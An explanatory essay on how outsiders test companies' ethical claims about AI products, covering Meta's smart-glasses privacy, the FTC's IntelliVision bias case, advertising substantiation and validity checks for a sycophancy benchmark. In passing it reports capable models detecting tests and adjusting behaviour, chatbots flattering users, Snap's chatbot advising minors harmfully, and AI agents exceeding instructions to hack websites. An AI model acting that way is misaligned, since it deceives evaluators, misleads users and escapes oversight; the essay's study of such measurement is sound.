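# Measuring the ethical properties of commercial AI products

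## What the ethical properties of an AI product are and who measures them

An ethical property of an AI product is a feature that matters morally to the people the product affects. Common examples are fairness, honesty, privacy and care for users' wellbeing. Companies advertise these properties, and researchers, government agencies and campaign groups have developed ways to check the claims from outside. Anyone with an account and enough time can run some of these checks, but others require evidence that only the company has.

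Meta's AI glasses need both kinds. They carry a camera, microphones and an assistant that answers questions about whatever the wearer is looking at. Meta's product page describes one feature under the heading *Privacy, built in every pair*, a white light that blinks while the camera records for the wearer's gallery. A buyer can check the light in a shop. In answers to common questions about the glasses, Meta (2026) also says that the people who can see a wearer's photos and videos are "You, and only you — unless you choose to share them". A buyer can't check this claim, because footage that goes to the assistant can be sent to Meta's servers, and nothing on the wearer's side shows who looks at it there.

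In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers reported that contract workers in Kenya had viewed footage from Meta's AI smart glasses to label it for AI training, and that some of it showed people undressing or using the bathroom. A class action followed in March. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026), a Fortune article on the case, reports that the plaintiffs widened it in August to cover bystanders whom the glasses had filmed. Meta disputes the allegations, and the plaintiffs have not proved them in court. The company acknowledges that it may review what people send to the assistant, after filtering it to protect privacy. *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) points out that the company's terms of service provide for review that "can be automated or manual". The phrase "only you" may be literally true if using the assistant counts as choosing to share, but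 a buyer who read no further would hardly have expected a contractor to see the footage.

### Terms and distinctions

A metric is a rule that turns observations of a product into a number, such as the share of false answers a chatbot gives to 200 factual questions. That share is a proxy for honesty, and researchers use the term construct validity for how well a proxy measures the property it stands for. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different products face the same questions. An audit is a broader examination of a system or a company against stated criteria, in which the auditor may run benchmarks, read documents and interview staff.

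The AI product that customers use consists of a trained model and the instructions, filters, memory and interface that the company adds to it. Two products with the same model can behave quite differently. The privacy of a pair of smart glasses, for example, depends much less on the model than on where the company sends recordings. Most evaluation nevertheless stops at the model, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper that argues for independent certification. Testing a model alone leaves out who uses the system, for what purpose and under what oversight.

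Trust is also distinct from trustworthiness, and either can exist without the other. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) defines trust as a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system, and trustworthiness as the properties of the system that justify relying on it. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) uses "calibrated trust", a term from earlier research on automation, for user confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. Too much confidence is overtrust and too little is undertrust. Even a perfectly safe system can produce either if nobody understands it.

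Opinion surveys measure trust. In a 2025 Pew survey that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 59% of the US public had little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts. Those figures don't measure whether a particular product deserves confidence, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that scholars use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute and for an observer's perception of it. A "trustworthiness score" built from customer ratings would measure perception, so a good advertising campaign could raise it even if the product stayed the same.

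Similarly, a company's process does not establish its product's outcomes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues class ethics boards, risk registers and staff training as "responsible AI" and reserve "trustworthy AI" for systems whose real-world effects an independent party can verify. They quote the researcher Buijsman, who objects that an account of process covers the steps a developer took "but not what the outcome is of these steps". Companies can also drop these processes without customers noticing. Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. Before a product launches, however, there are no outcomes to inspect, and process may be most of the evidence available.

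Mehrotra and colleagues use a finer division, from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, between the values designers intend, the values they succeed in building into a system, and the values the system realises in practice. Meta may intend the glasses to protect privacy and may have built some protection into the light and the filters. But a person in the background of a video cares about whether they keep their privacy in practice, which is a separate matter.

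### What the metrics could cover

Public bodies have listed the properties a trustworthy AI system should have. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, sets seven requirements. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, names seven characteristics. NIST is now revising the framework. The lists overlap heavily but group the properties differently.

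| EU requirement | Nearest NIST characteristic | Something a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None of its own | Whether a user can override a decision or reach a person |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Error rates; how often the product assists with dangerous requests |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | What data leaves the device, who sees it, whether deletion works |
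| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Whether users learn that they are dealing with an AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Gaps in error rates between groups; access for disabled users |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None of its own | Energy per request; effects on society over several years |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Whether outsiders can audit the system and complainants get redress |

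NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other properties, since a system that does its job badly cannot be trustworthy, however private or well documented it is. It also calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which makes it hard to justify averaging seven scores into one. Improving one property can also worsen another. Where data is sparse, for example, a technique that protects privacy can lower accuracy, which can affect fairness.

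NIST leaves the choice of metrics and passing thresholds to human judgment. In July 2020, the European group turned its requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. Neither list has an entry for honesty, although it is an obvious thing to want from a chatbot. A list by the psychologist Bertram Malle, which Mehrotra and colleagues cite, comes closer to how people judge one another: competence, reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity.

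### Where the evidence lies

To measure any property on these lists, an outsider needs to know where to find evidence of it. Evidence of bias and honesty appears in a product's outputs. A tester can send a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the results differ, or ask a chatbot questions with known answers and count the wrong ones. This evidence is the cheapest to collect, and anyone else can repeat the test. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most capable systems can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour, in which case the score describes only how they behave when tested. Outputs also don't fully show whether a product is fair. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are fairly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

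Information about the sources of training data and the way a company governs its products comes mainly from documents: technical reports, privacy policies, and the "system cards" in which developers describe a system's tests and limitations. A close reader can learn a good deal from them. In its legal notice for the glasses, for example, Meta discloses that trained staff review stored voice recordings, with the pitch altered to protect the speaker. But companies write these documents themselves, and disclosing a defect does not fix it. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that an opaque one is hard to assess for any of these qualities.

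Only people inside a company can see what it does with users' data. A tester could not learn by questioning the glasses whether anyone in Kenya watched the video. The public heard about it because workers talked to reporters. Meta says that it filters footage to remove identifying information, but the original complaint alleges that some workers saw identifiable faces. Settling this would require access to the filter and a sample of the footage that passes through it.

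Some ethical properties show only in what happens to people over time. A transcript of one conversation can't show whether a companion chatbot leaves its users more or less lonely. The metrics companies collect can also be misleading. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that engagement tracks attention and revenue rather than wellbeing, and sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, raises satisfaction scores while making the answers less reliable. Aviation has mandatory incident reporting, and medicine monitors drugs for side effects after they go on sale, but the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures.

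Privacy problems can arise in all four places. A product can leak personal details in its outputs, its policy may permit more than customers expect, staff may break the policy, and exposure may harm someone years later. A test of only one of these can easily be advertised as a test of privacy as a whole.

### Why claims go unchecked

Checking costs money, and the people who would benefit are scattered. Economic theory also gives a reason to think that the market will not supply good products unaided. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, using the example of second-hand cars, where the bad ones are called "lemons". Suppose half the AI assistants on sale protect users' data and are worth $100 a year to a customer, while the other half do not and are worth $60. All of them advertise privacy. A customer who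 cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $80. If protecting data brings a firm's costs to $90 per customer, the firm loses $10 on every sale, so it drops the protection or leaves the market. Customers come to expect the worse product and offer $60. The better product disappears, even though customers would have paid enough to cover its costs if they could have recognised it.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply this to AI generally. Buyers cannot distinguish systems with good outcomes from poor ones "wrapped in identical marketing language", so they discount every claim equally, and a firm cannot charge extra for its safety teams and ethics boards. Their clearest evidence concerns investors. Of 56 venture capital practitioners who answered a 2026 survey, 73% expected firms that take responsible AI more seriously to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house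 expertise in the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey was small and recorded opinions, so it does not show that careful firms lose money.

According to the paper, a careful firm cannot escape the trap by publishing everything, because disclosure puts it at a disadvantage. Regulators, plaintiffs and competitors can use a frank list of its system's weaknesses against it, while a rival that publishes little avoids this risk. Readers also cannot verify the list.

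The comparison with cars needs two amendments. First, the buyer of a lemon finds out when it breaks down, but the wearer of AI glasses may never learn who saw a recording. Economists call such products credence goods, and even buyers' experience with them does not correct the market. Second, the glasses can also harm bystanders, which weakens the argument because it assumes that the person who pays is the person harmed. Better information for buyers would not solve this by itself, since fully informed customers might still decline to pay for a stranger's privacy. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, thinks that existing privacy law protects the wearer rather than the people in the frame.

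Ethics washing means presenting a company or product as more ethical than its conduct or performance supports. Companies benefit from it where claims are easy to make and rarely checked. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the term to cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The term is modelled on greenwashing, the same practice with environmental claims. In *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, Elsayed (2026) gives the example of a firm that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it, and observes that both practices exploit claims that outsiders struggle to verify. Even a true statement about a minor feature can be ethics washing, so a tester has to ask what a customer would take the claim to mean.

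### Who does the testing

The company that makes the product usually tests it first and has the most access, including to code, logs and user data, but it also has the strongest interest in a good result. A government laboratory can run the same test on many vendors' systems, as NIST does with face recognition. Academics build public benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM Safety, and publish their methods, but they often have no more access than a paying customer. Charities and consumer groups compare companies on the public's behalf, as the non-profit Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index. Users run into harms that no professional thought to look for, but they rarely record them in a form that others can count.

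Paid certifiers, often hired by the firm they examine, check a product or organisation against a fixed standard and award a mark. The Swiss Digital Initiative developed one such mark for consumers, the Digital Trust Label. Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten instruments, including laws, standards, benchmarks and company toolkits, and rated only the Label as a strong signal to the market. None of the ten required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

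## Turning an advertised claim into a statement that can be tested

A tester first has to decide what the company's claim means. "Zero bias" could mean that the product makes mistakes about men and women equally often, or that its designers had no prejudice, and testing one meaning doesn't show whether the other is true. A tester who chooses the meaning after seeing the results can make almost any product pass or fail.

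Before testing an advertised claim, the tester settles what it means by recording it, classifying it, listing what a reasonable buyer could take it to mean, and writing down what result would refute each reading. Much of this method comes from advertising law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, has applied similar reasoning to claims about mouthwash, encyclopedias and television antennas. In December 2024 it applied such reasoning to face recognition software that IntelliVision, a Californian company, had advertised as free of racial and gender bias.

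### From a slogan to a test

A usable record of a claim has its exact words, the place and dates where they appeared, and the intended audience. Companies rewrite their web pages, so a tester should save a dated copy of the whole page, including the fine print. The audience matters because the same words can mean different things to different people. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) takes the viewpoint of a reasonable member of the group that an advertisement targets. It judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know, and it makes allowance for children when the advertisement is for toys. An engineer who reads that a face recognition system is "accurate" may ask which of its two error rates the company means, but someone buying a door lock that uses the system probably won't.

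Claims come in four types, which need different evidence. An absolute claim, such as "zero bias" or "cannot be fooled", allows no exceptions. A single counterexample can refute it, but no test of a reasonable size can prove it. For example, a face lock that is fooled by one photo in every hundred would still reject all 300 photos in a test about 5% of the time.

A comparative claim, such as "among the most accurate", needs named competitors, a date, a test that all of them took, and a decision about how high a product must rank to count as "among" the most accurate. A process claim describes something the company did, such as training a system on millions of faces. Questioning the product can't settle it, because the evidence is in the company's records. An aspirational claim, such as "built responsibly", expresses an attitude or intention without specifying a result.

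Real advertisements mix the types. IntelliVision's website promised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces", which combines an absolute claim about bias, a process claim about training, and a causal claim that the training is the reason for the lack of bias. A tester should separate these claims, since one may be true and the others false.

The list of readings should include those that reasonable buyers might have and leave out eccentric ones. In the FTC's standard example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio who sells it isn't being deceptive. A tester who isn't sure which readings are reasonable can show the advertisement to a few dozen people from its intended audience and ask what they conclude about the product. Advertising researchers call this a copy test, and it costs little compared with testing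 the product against a reading that no customer shares.

Before collecting data, the tester states what result would refute each remaining reading of the claim. For "zero bias", this has to include how large a gap in error rates would count against the claim, because two sets of photos rarely give identical error rates even if the software treats everyone alike. If no result could refute a reading, the tester should say so and leave that reading out of the score.

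### The case against IntelliVision

IntelliVision sold its software to manufacturers, system integrators and large organisations. Consumers used it in two products from IntelliVision's parent company, a home security system and a smart home touch panel, which they could unlock with their faces. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the bias claims ran on the company's website from late 2018 to early 2024. The high-accuracy claim appeared in presentations to trade customers. The table applies the procedure to the four main claims; the readings and refuting results are illustrations, not the FTC's wording.

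| Claim | Type | A reasonable reading | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | Absolute | The software makes each kind of error equally often for every race and for both sexes | A gap in either error rate that is too large to be chance |
| A photo or video image cannot fool the system | Absolute | No picture of a face ever passes for a live person | One picture that does |
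| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Comparative | The software ranks near the top of an independent test that its competitors also took | A rank far down the list |
| Trained on "millions of faces" | Process | The training photos showed millions of different people | Company records that show far fewer people |

The FTC didn't have to run its own test for the first and third claims, because IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST publishes its results. The error rates differed by sex and by region of birth, the closest measure to race in this comparison. As of 19 December 2023, the software also ranked outside the top 100 on false non-match rate, the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that a system wrongly rejects.

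This evidence is good enough for the claims it addresses, but it has limits. The complaint doesn't give the size of IntelliVision's own gaps. A gap of any size disproves an absolute claim, but a buyer choosing between two locks would want the number. It also gives a rank only for the error that shuts the owner out, although the owner of a security system may care more about the error that lets a stranger in. Rank depends on the category too. *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, a report in the trade publication Biometric Update, lists the company's 2022 algorithm in 74th and 95th place in two NIST tests of searching a database for a face. Few buyers would call that "one of the highest" either. But a company that came 8th in one list and 110th in another could advertise the first, so a tester should name the list in advance.

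The training claim shows why exact wording matters. The FTC alleges that IntelliVision used photos of about 100,000 people and then generated multiple variants of those images and faces by computer. Elsewhere on its site, the company said it had trained the software on "millions of images", which might be literally true with enough variants. But the variants don't make "millions of faces" true, at least as a buyer would naturally read it, and the false advertising charge covers only the claim about faces. The difference matters for bias because altered copies of one person's photo add little information about what other people look like.

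The complaint alleges that IntelliVision's own tests were too weak to support the absolute claim that no picture could fool the system, and that the tests didn't compare demographic groups. It doesn't allege that anyone ever fooled the system.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

That last charge rests on a rule called substantiation. In a further policy statement, the FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it, because making a factual claim implies that the company has grounds for it. A company without grounds has misled the buyer about having them, even if the claim turns out to be true.

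How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field would think sufficient. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* sets a higher standard for claims about health benefits and safety features, which require competent and reliable scientific evidence. A company that calls a chatbot safe for teenagers might well have to meet that standard.

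A tester has to establish both whether the claim is true of the product and what evidence the company had when it made the claim. Suppose a firm advertises in January that its assistant deletes voice recordings within 24 hours, but doesn't check until June, when it finds that the deletion works. The claim was true all along, but for five months the firm had no basis for making it. The June result doesn't undo that violation, though the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to sue and how broad an order to seek. Another firm's claim might be supported by a sound test in January but shown to be false by a better test in June.

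In its complaint against IntelliVision, the FTC alleged that the claims about top accuracy and millions of faces were false or misleading. For the claims about bias and spoofing, it alleged that they were false or misleading or that the company had not substantiated them, so it did not commit itself to proving that they were false or misleading. The case is not an official finding that the software was racist, because the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations and no court examined them.

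An outside tester can apply the distinction by asking the company what evidence it has for the claim and when it obtained that evidence. If the company doesn't answer, the tester should report that it provided no support, and call the claim false only if a test result refutes it.

In January 2025 the FTC voted 5-0 to make the settlement final, after a public comment period that drew no comments. The FTC's *Decision and Order* lasts for 20 years. It prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting the accuracy of its face recognition, how it performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or how well it detects spoofing. The company also may not make any claim about accuracy, lack of bias or spoofing detection without competent and reliable testing, which means objective testing by qualified people using methods that experts in the field accept.

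The company must also document the dates, methods and results of the tests, the number of images, the number of different people in them, any technique used to alter the images, and any information that contradicts the results. With these records, an inspector could tell if the company had presented 100,000 people as millions.

The order did not require IntelliVision to pay anything, though the FTC said each violation of it could bring a penalty of up to $51,744. Nor did it require the company to make the software less biased. IntelliVision could keep selling the same algorithm as long as it stopped advertising equal treatment that it couldn't demonstrate. Leaving the algorithm unchanged is a weakness if the aim is fairer products, but limiting the order to advertising let the FTC act without first deciding what fairness is.

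### When "bias" has several meanings

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the complaint but worried that the case might seem to decide that "unbiased" must mean equal error rates across race and sex, which he denied. He listed other possible tests: whether the developers intended to discriminate, how hard they tried to avoid artificial disparities in training, and whether a disparity reflects a real difference, or a limit on knowledge that would be impossible or uneconomical to overcome. He called the question of what "unbiased" means "open to philosophical and political dispute" and declined to answer it.

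He still voted for the bias charge. IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, leaving buyers to resolve the ambiguity, so in his view it had to substantiate "all reasonable interpretations that consumers may have given its claim". A reasonable buyer could take "zero bias" to mean that rates of false positives and false negatives were equal across groups, and the software's were not. The 1983 policy already applied this principle. Under it, a seller whose words convey several meanings to reasonable people is liable if one of them is false.

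This argument is useful to testers because they only need to show that a reasonable buyer could read the claim in a certain way and that the product fails on that reading. They don't have to settle philosophical questions about fairness first.

But the readings can conflict. Suppose a face lock applies the same similarity threshold to everyone. It wrongly admits 1 in 10,000 male strangers and 3 in 10,000 female strangers, and it shuts out 1% of owners of either sex. The maker can raise the threshold for women until the rates for strangers match, but then the lock shuts out more female owners, perhaps 2%. It also applies a stricter rule to women, which some buyers would call bias. Until the maker has a better algorithm, it can satisfy one reading only by failing another. For products that predict something more common in one group than another, such as loan defaults, a better algorithm may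 not help, because researchers have proved that some common fairness criteria can't all hold at once except in special cases. Under Ferguson's rule, the maker of such a product might never be able to call it unbiased.

This follows, but it isn't much of an injustice, because the company can still say which meaning it intends. It could say, for example, that false match rates for men and women differed by less than a tenth in a named test on a named date. That claim has one main reading, and a result could refute it. If the product can satisfy only some meanings of "unbiased", buyers have an interest in knowing which ones, and they can't learn this from the word alone.

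The rule is harder to defend where the definition is too technical for the audience. The FTC's policy says that accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, so a company can't advertise "zero bias" in large letters and rely on a footnote to define it. A careful firm might then say nothing about fairness, and customers would learn less. A lot also depends on who decides which readings are reasonable. Ferguson cited no survey of IntelliVision's customers. His reading was safe because most of them were manufacturers and integrators, who probably think in error rates, but it would need more support for an advertisement to the general public.

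The conflict arose in practice in July 2026, when the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, proposed a policy on AI companies that steer their systems' answers. The agency said that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses may be breaking the law against deception (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). The National Consumer Law Center objects, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, that the proposal treats the removal of bias as a form of bias. The same adjustment could therefore make a chatbot less biased in the view of the Center's lawyers and more biased in the FTC's. A company that advertises an "unbiased" chatbot may be unable to satisfy both, so it has good reason to state which meaning it intends.

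### What can be tested in an aspirational claim

A claim like "built responsibly" is hard to refute because, whatever a tester finds, the company can reply that it tried. The law mostly allows such language. The FTC generally doesn't pursue honest statements of opinion or puffery, its term for obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. AI companies' slogans often fall into these categories. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) gives as examples "Meet your thinking partner", "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion", which the FTC had quoted from the marketing of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

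The FTC had inferred from such material that the whole industry promises the best output its technology allows. Sayyed replies that the agency would need surveys or copy tests for each company to show that customers understand the slogans to make this promise. The FTC's main evidence was a figure that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed points out that this shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how companies train them. He is right on this point, and the same objection applies to a campaign group that reads a detailed promise into a tagline.

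A vague phrase isn't always legally safe, though. The FTC once rejected the puffery defence from a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the exaggerated claims around the phrase led customers to take it seriously. The defence might also fail for "truth-seeking" if the phrase appears next to a chart of accuracy scores.

Testers can look for concrete statements beside an aspirational claim. Meta's heading for its smart glasses, *Privacy, built in every pair*, can't be refuted on its own, but testers can check whether the recording light described under it works. They can also run a copy test, which asks consumers what they understand an ad to mean. The test might show that most buyers read the heading as a factual claim that no stranger will watch their videos.

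The third approach is to test what the phrase presupposes. "Built responsibly" implies, at a minimum, that the company took some precautions before launch. A tester can ask which harms the company looked for, who had the power to delay the product, and whether the company followed its own published policy. A company that can't produce any record of this work fails to meet even the weakest reading of its slogan. Extensive records show effort, but the product may still be harmful.

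Legal action against Snap, the company that owns Snapchat, depends on this difference. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, describes complaints by the attorneys general of Utah, Texas and Arkansas, who accuse Snap of deceiving customers by calling its My AI chatbot "safe and age-appropriate" and "designed with safety in mind". They allege that the chatbot gave tips on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent and advice about sex between a 13-year-old and an adult. Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, considers this a simple case of deception. If the allegations are true, he is right about the first phrase, since hardly any parent would accept those answers as age-appropriate. The second phrase is harder to refute with transcripts alone, because a company can design a product with safety in mind and still fail to make it safe. Evidence against it would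 have to come from Snap's records, which might show, for instance, that nobody tested the chatbot from a child's account before release.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Most American cases about AI advertising have concerned what a product can do. Sayyed lists IntelliVision alongside DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer"; Evolv, which sells weapons scanners; and Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text and received its order in August 2025. A year later the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 in total over allegations that they deceived customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". IntelliVision's case is the clearest precedent of these for a claim about fairness.

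The FTC's July 2026 proposal would extend deception law from claims about ability to claims about purpose. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) warns that companies may deceive customers if they distort a system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. According to the law firm Covington's summary on Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal would generally not apply to mistakes caused by the technology's limits, and a prominent disclosure could protect a company. Testers would have difficulty distinguishing a deliberate slant from an ordinary error using outputs alone, so they would need training instructions or other internal evidence.

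Moriarty observes that the same theory could apply well beyond ideology. If customers reasonably expect an assistant to recommend products in their interest and not an advertiser's, a company whose assistant does otherwise would have to tell them clearly. He also finds the proposal hard to reconcile with Ferguson's earlier dissent when the FTC referred a complaint against Snap to the Department of Justice. Ferguson wrote that the complaint misread the law and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two positions are consistent.

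On 30 September 2026 the FTC also confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In the preceding months the companies had disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions and hacking outside websites. By mid-October the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). An FTC spokesperson gave no details when confirming the investigation, so it is unclear whether it covers the companies' advertising.

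European rules also put the burden of proof on the advertiser. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. In the UK, the advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has also been able to decide without going to court that a company has misled consumers, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These general consumer rules don't define an unbiased or responsible AI product, so a regulator would still have to work out how the average consumer understands those words. The EU directive covers only sales to consumers, so IntelliVision's presentations to manufacturers would come under a separate directive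 on advertising between businesses.

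## Defining the property and checking that a test measures it

Fairness, honesty and care for users are constructs, meaning abstract qualities that nobody can observe directly. A tester has to infer them from evidence such as error rates or the wording of answers. Choosing what to observe is called operationalising the construct. A poor choice can produce a precise, repeatable number that has little to do with the advertised property.

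Social scientists have faced this problem for decades when measuring intelligence, democracy or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied their methods to AI. One of its examples is software that picks American patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes are meant for people with the greatest needs, but costs are easier to predict than needs, so the designers used future cost as a proxy. Black patients often have less access to care than equally ill white patients, so their care costs less. Even a model that predicted cost perfectly would therefore miss some of the people with the greatest needs. In one model that used this proxy, only 18% of the patients picked were Black.

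Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness to mismatches between a property and the proxy used to measure it. Computer scientists tend to treat the proxy as the property itself, so nobody checks whether the two differ.

### From a broad idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels, adapting a scheme from political science. The first is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word. The second is a precise definition that links the concept to things a tester can observe. The third is the instrument, which consists of the prompts, instructions to raters and scoring rules. The fourth is the measurements the instrument produces. Separating the definition from the instrument lets more people take part, including parents and nurses who can dispute a definition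 even if they probably couldn't dispute a scoring script.

Suppose a company advertises that "this assistant does not flatter its users". Flattery, or sycophancy, in the broad sense includes praising a dull poem, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and approving of selfish behaviour. Most earlier studies counted agreement with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in Science, that this method misses replies that contradict users but still flatter them, such as "You did what's right for you" in response to "I think I did something wrong".

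The definition therefore covers approval of the user's actions, views and self-image, but the test measures only whether a reply explicitly approves of something the user has done or plans to do.

The instrument had three sets of prompts. The first had 3,027 general requests for advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The third had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. A language model then sorted the replies. The score, which the paper calls the action endorsement rate, is *A* / (*A* + *D*), where *A* is the number of replies that explicitly approved of the action and *D* is the number that explicitly disapproved.

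Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit cases and approved of 47% of the harmful acts on which they gave a verdict. On the general questions, humans approved 39% of the time and the models' rate was "48% higher". This probably means 48 percentage points higher, which would put the models' rate at about 87%, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. The headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans, is also close to the simple average of 48, 51 and 47.

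The scoring rule affects these numbers a good deal. It excludes replies that neither approve nor disapprove, which left the median model with only 1,432 of its 6,560 replies to the harmful statements. An approval rate of 47% among those is roughly a tenth of all replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study describes counting only explicit approval as the conservative choice. That is conservative about what counts as flattery, but excluding neutral replies from the denominator raises the rate. The preprint reports that the findings hold under other definitions, including ones that count implicit approval. A tester could publish the approval rate both with and without neutral replies in the denominator.

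The human figure of 0% on the Reddit posts also needs careful interpretation. It is 0% because the researchers kept only posts where the majority had condemned the author. An individual reader would sometimes have taken the author's side.

Wallach and colleagues add that a tester must say which population the prompts represent. Reddit quarrels are not a random sample of what customers ask an assistant, so the 51% is not an estimate of how often an assistant will flatter customers. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so checking the advertisement would require running the prompts again on the current product.

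### Four ways to check the test

A test should first be reliable, which means that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teaching ability hardly changes that fast. A reliable test can still be invalid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random errors make a measurement unreliable and systematic errors make it invalid. Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too heavy, for example, are reliable but not valid.

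Construct validity is a matter of degree, and a tester argues for it with several kinds of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven, four of which are the most useful for testing a product.

Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the whole property and nothing else. To check it, a tester lists the parts of the definition, marks which ones have test items, and asks people with first-hand experience of the property what is missing. Wallach and colleagues imagine a test that measures demeaning text about social groups by counting comparisons to animals or diseases. Disabled people might object that it misses text calling them "inspirational". The sycophancy test has good content validity for the claim "does not approve of bad behaviour", but much weaker content validity for "does not flatter its users", because it doesn't check whether a product overpraises users' poems or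 abandons correct answers to please them.

A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other, already validated measures of the same property. Researchers can check this by running the same products through a second such test and seeing whether the scores rise and fall together. Cheng and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the Reddit verdicts with the judgments of online crowdworkers, and their results held. However, agreement can mislead if both tests share a mistake. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. These tools would probably agree with one another, but they all use arrests as a proxy for crimes, so they miss crimes that lead to no arrest and count false arrests.

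Customer ratings would be a poor second measure of flattery. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, and often described the flattering systems as "objective" or "fair". *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* introduces a questionnaire in which students rate how sycophantic their AI tutor is. It reports that the scores agree with related measures and capture something distinct from laziness and dependence. The questionnaire may measure students' impressions well, but someone who mistakes flattery for objectivity will give good scores to the most flattering products.

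A test has discriminant validity if its score correlates with other properties no more strongly than the property it is meant to measure does. Evaluators can check this by measuring, on the same products, the property most likely to be mistaken for the intended one. For flattery, one such property is friendliness, and a company might excuse a flattering product as merely friendly. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies, warm or machine-like, separately from whether the replies expressed approval of the user. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, so approval and warmth can be separated.

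Harshness can also be mistaken for the property being measured. An assistant that condemned everybody would get a perfect score on the Reddit posts, because every author in the set was in the wrong. A tester should add posts whose authors the community cleared, and count how often the assistant condemns those authors.

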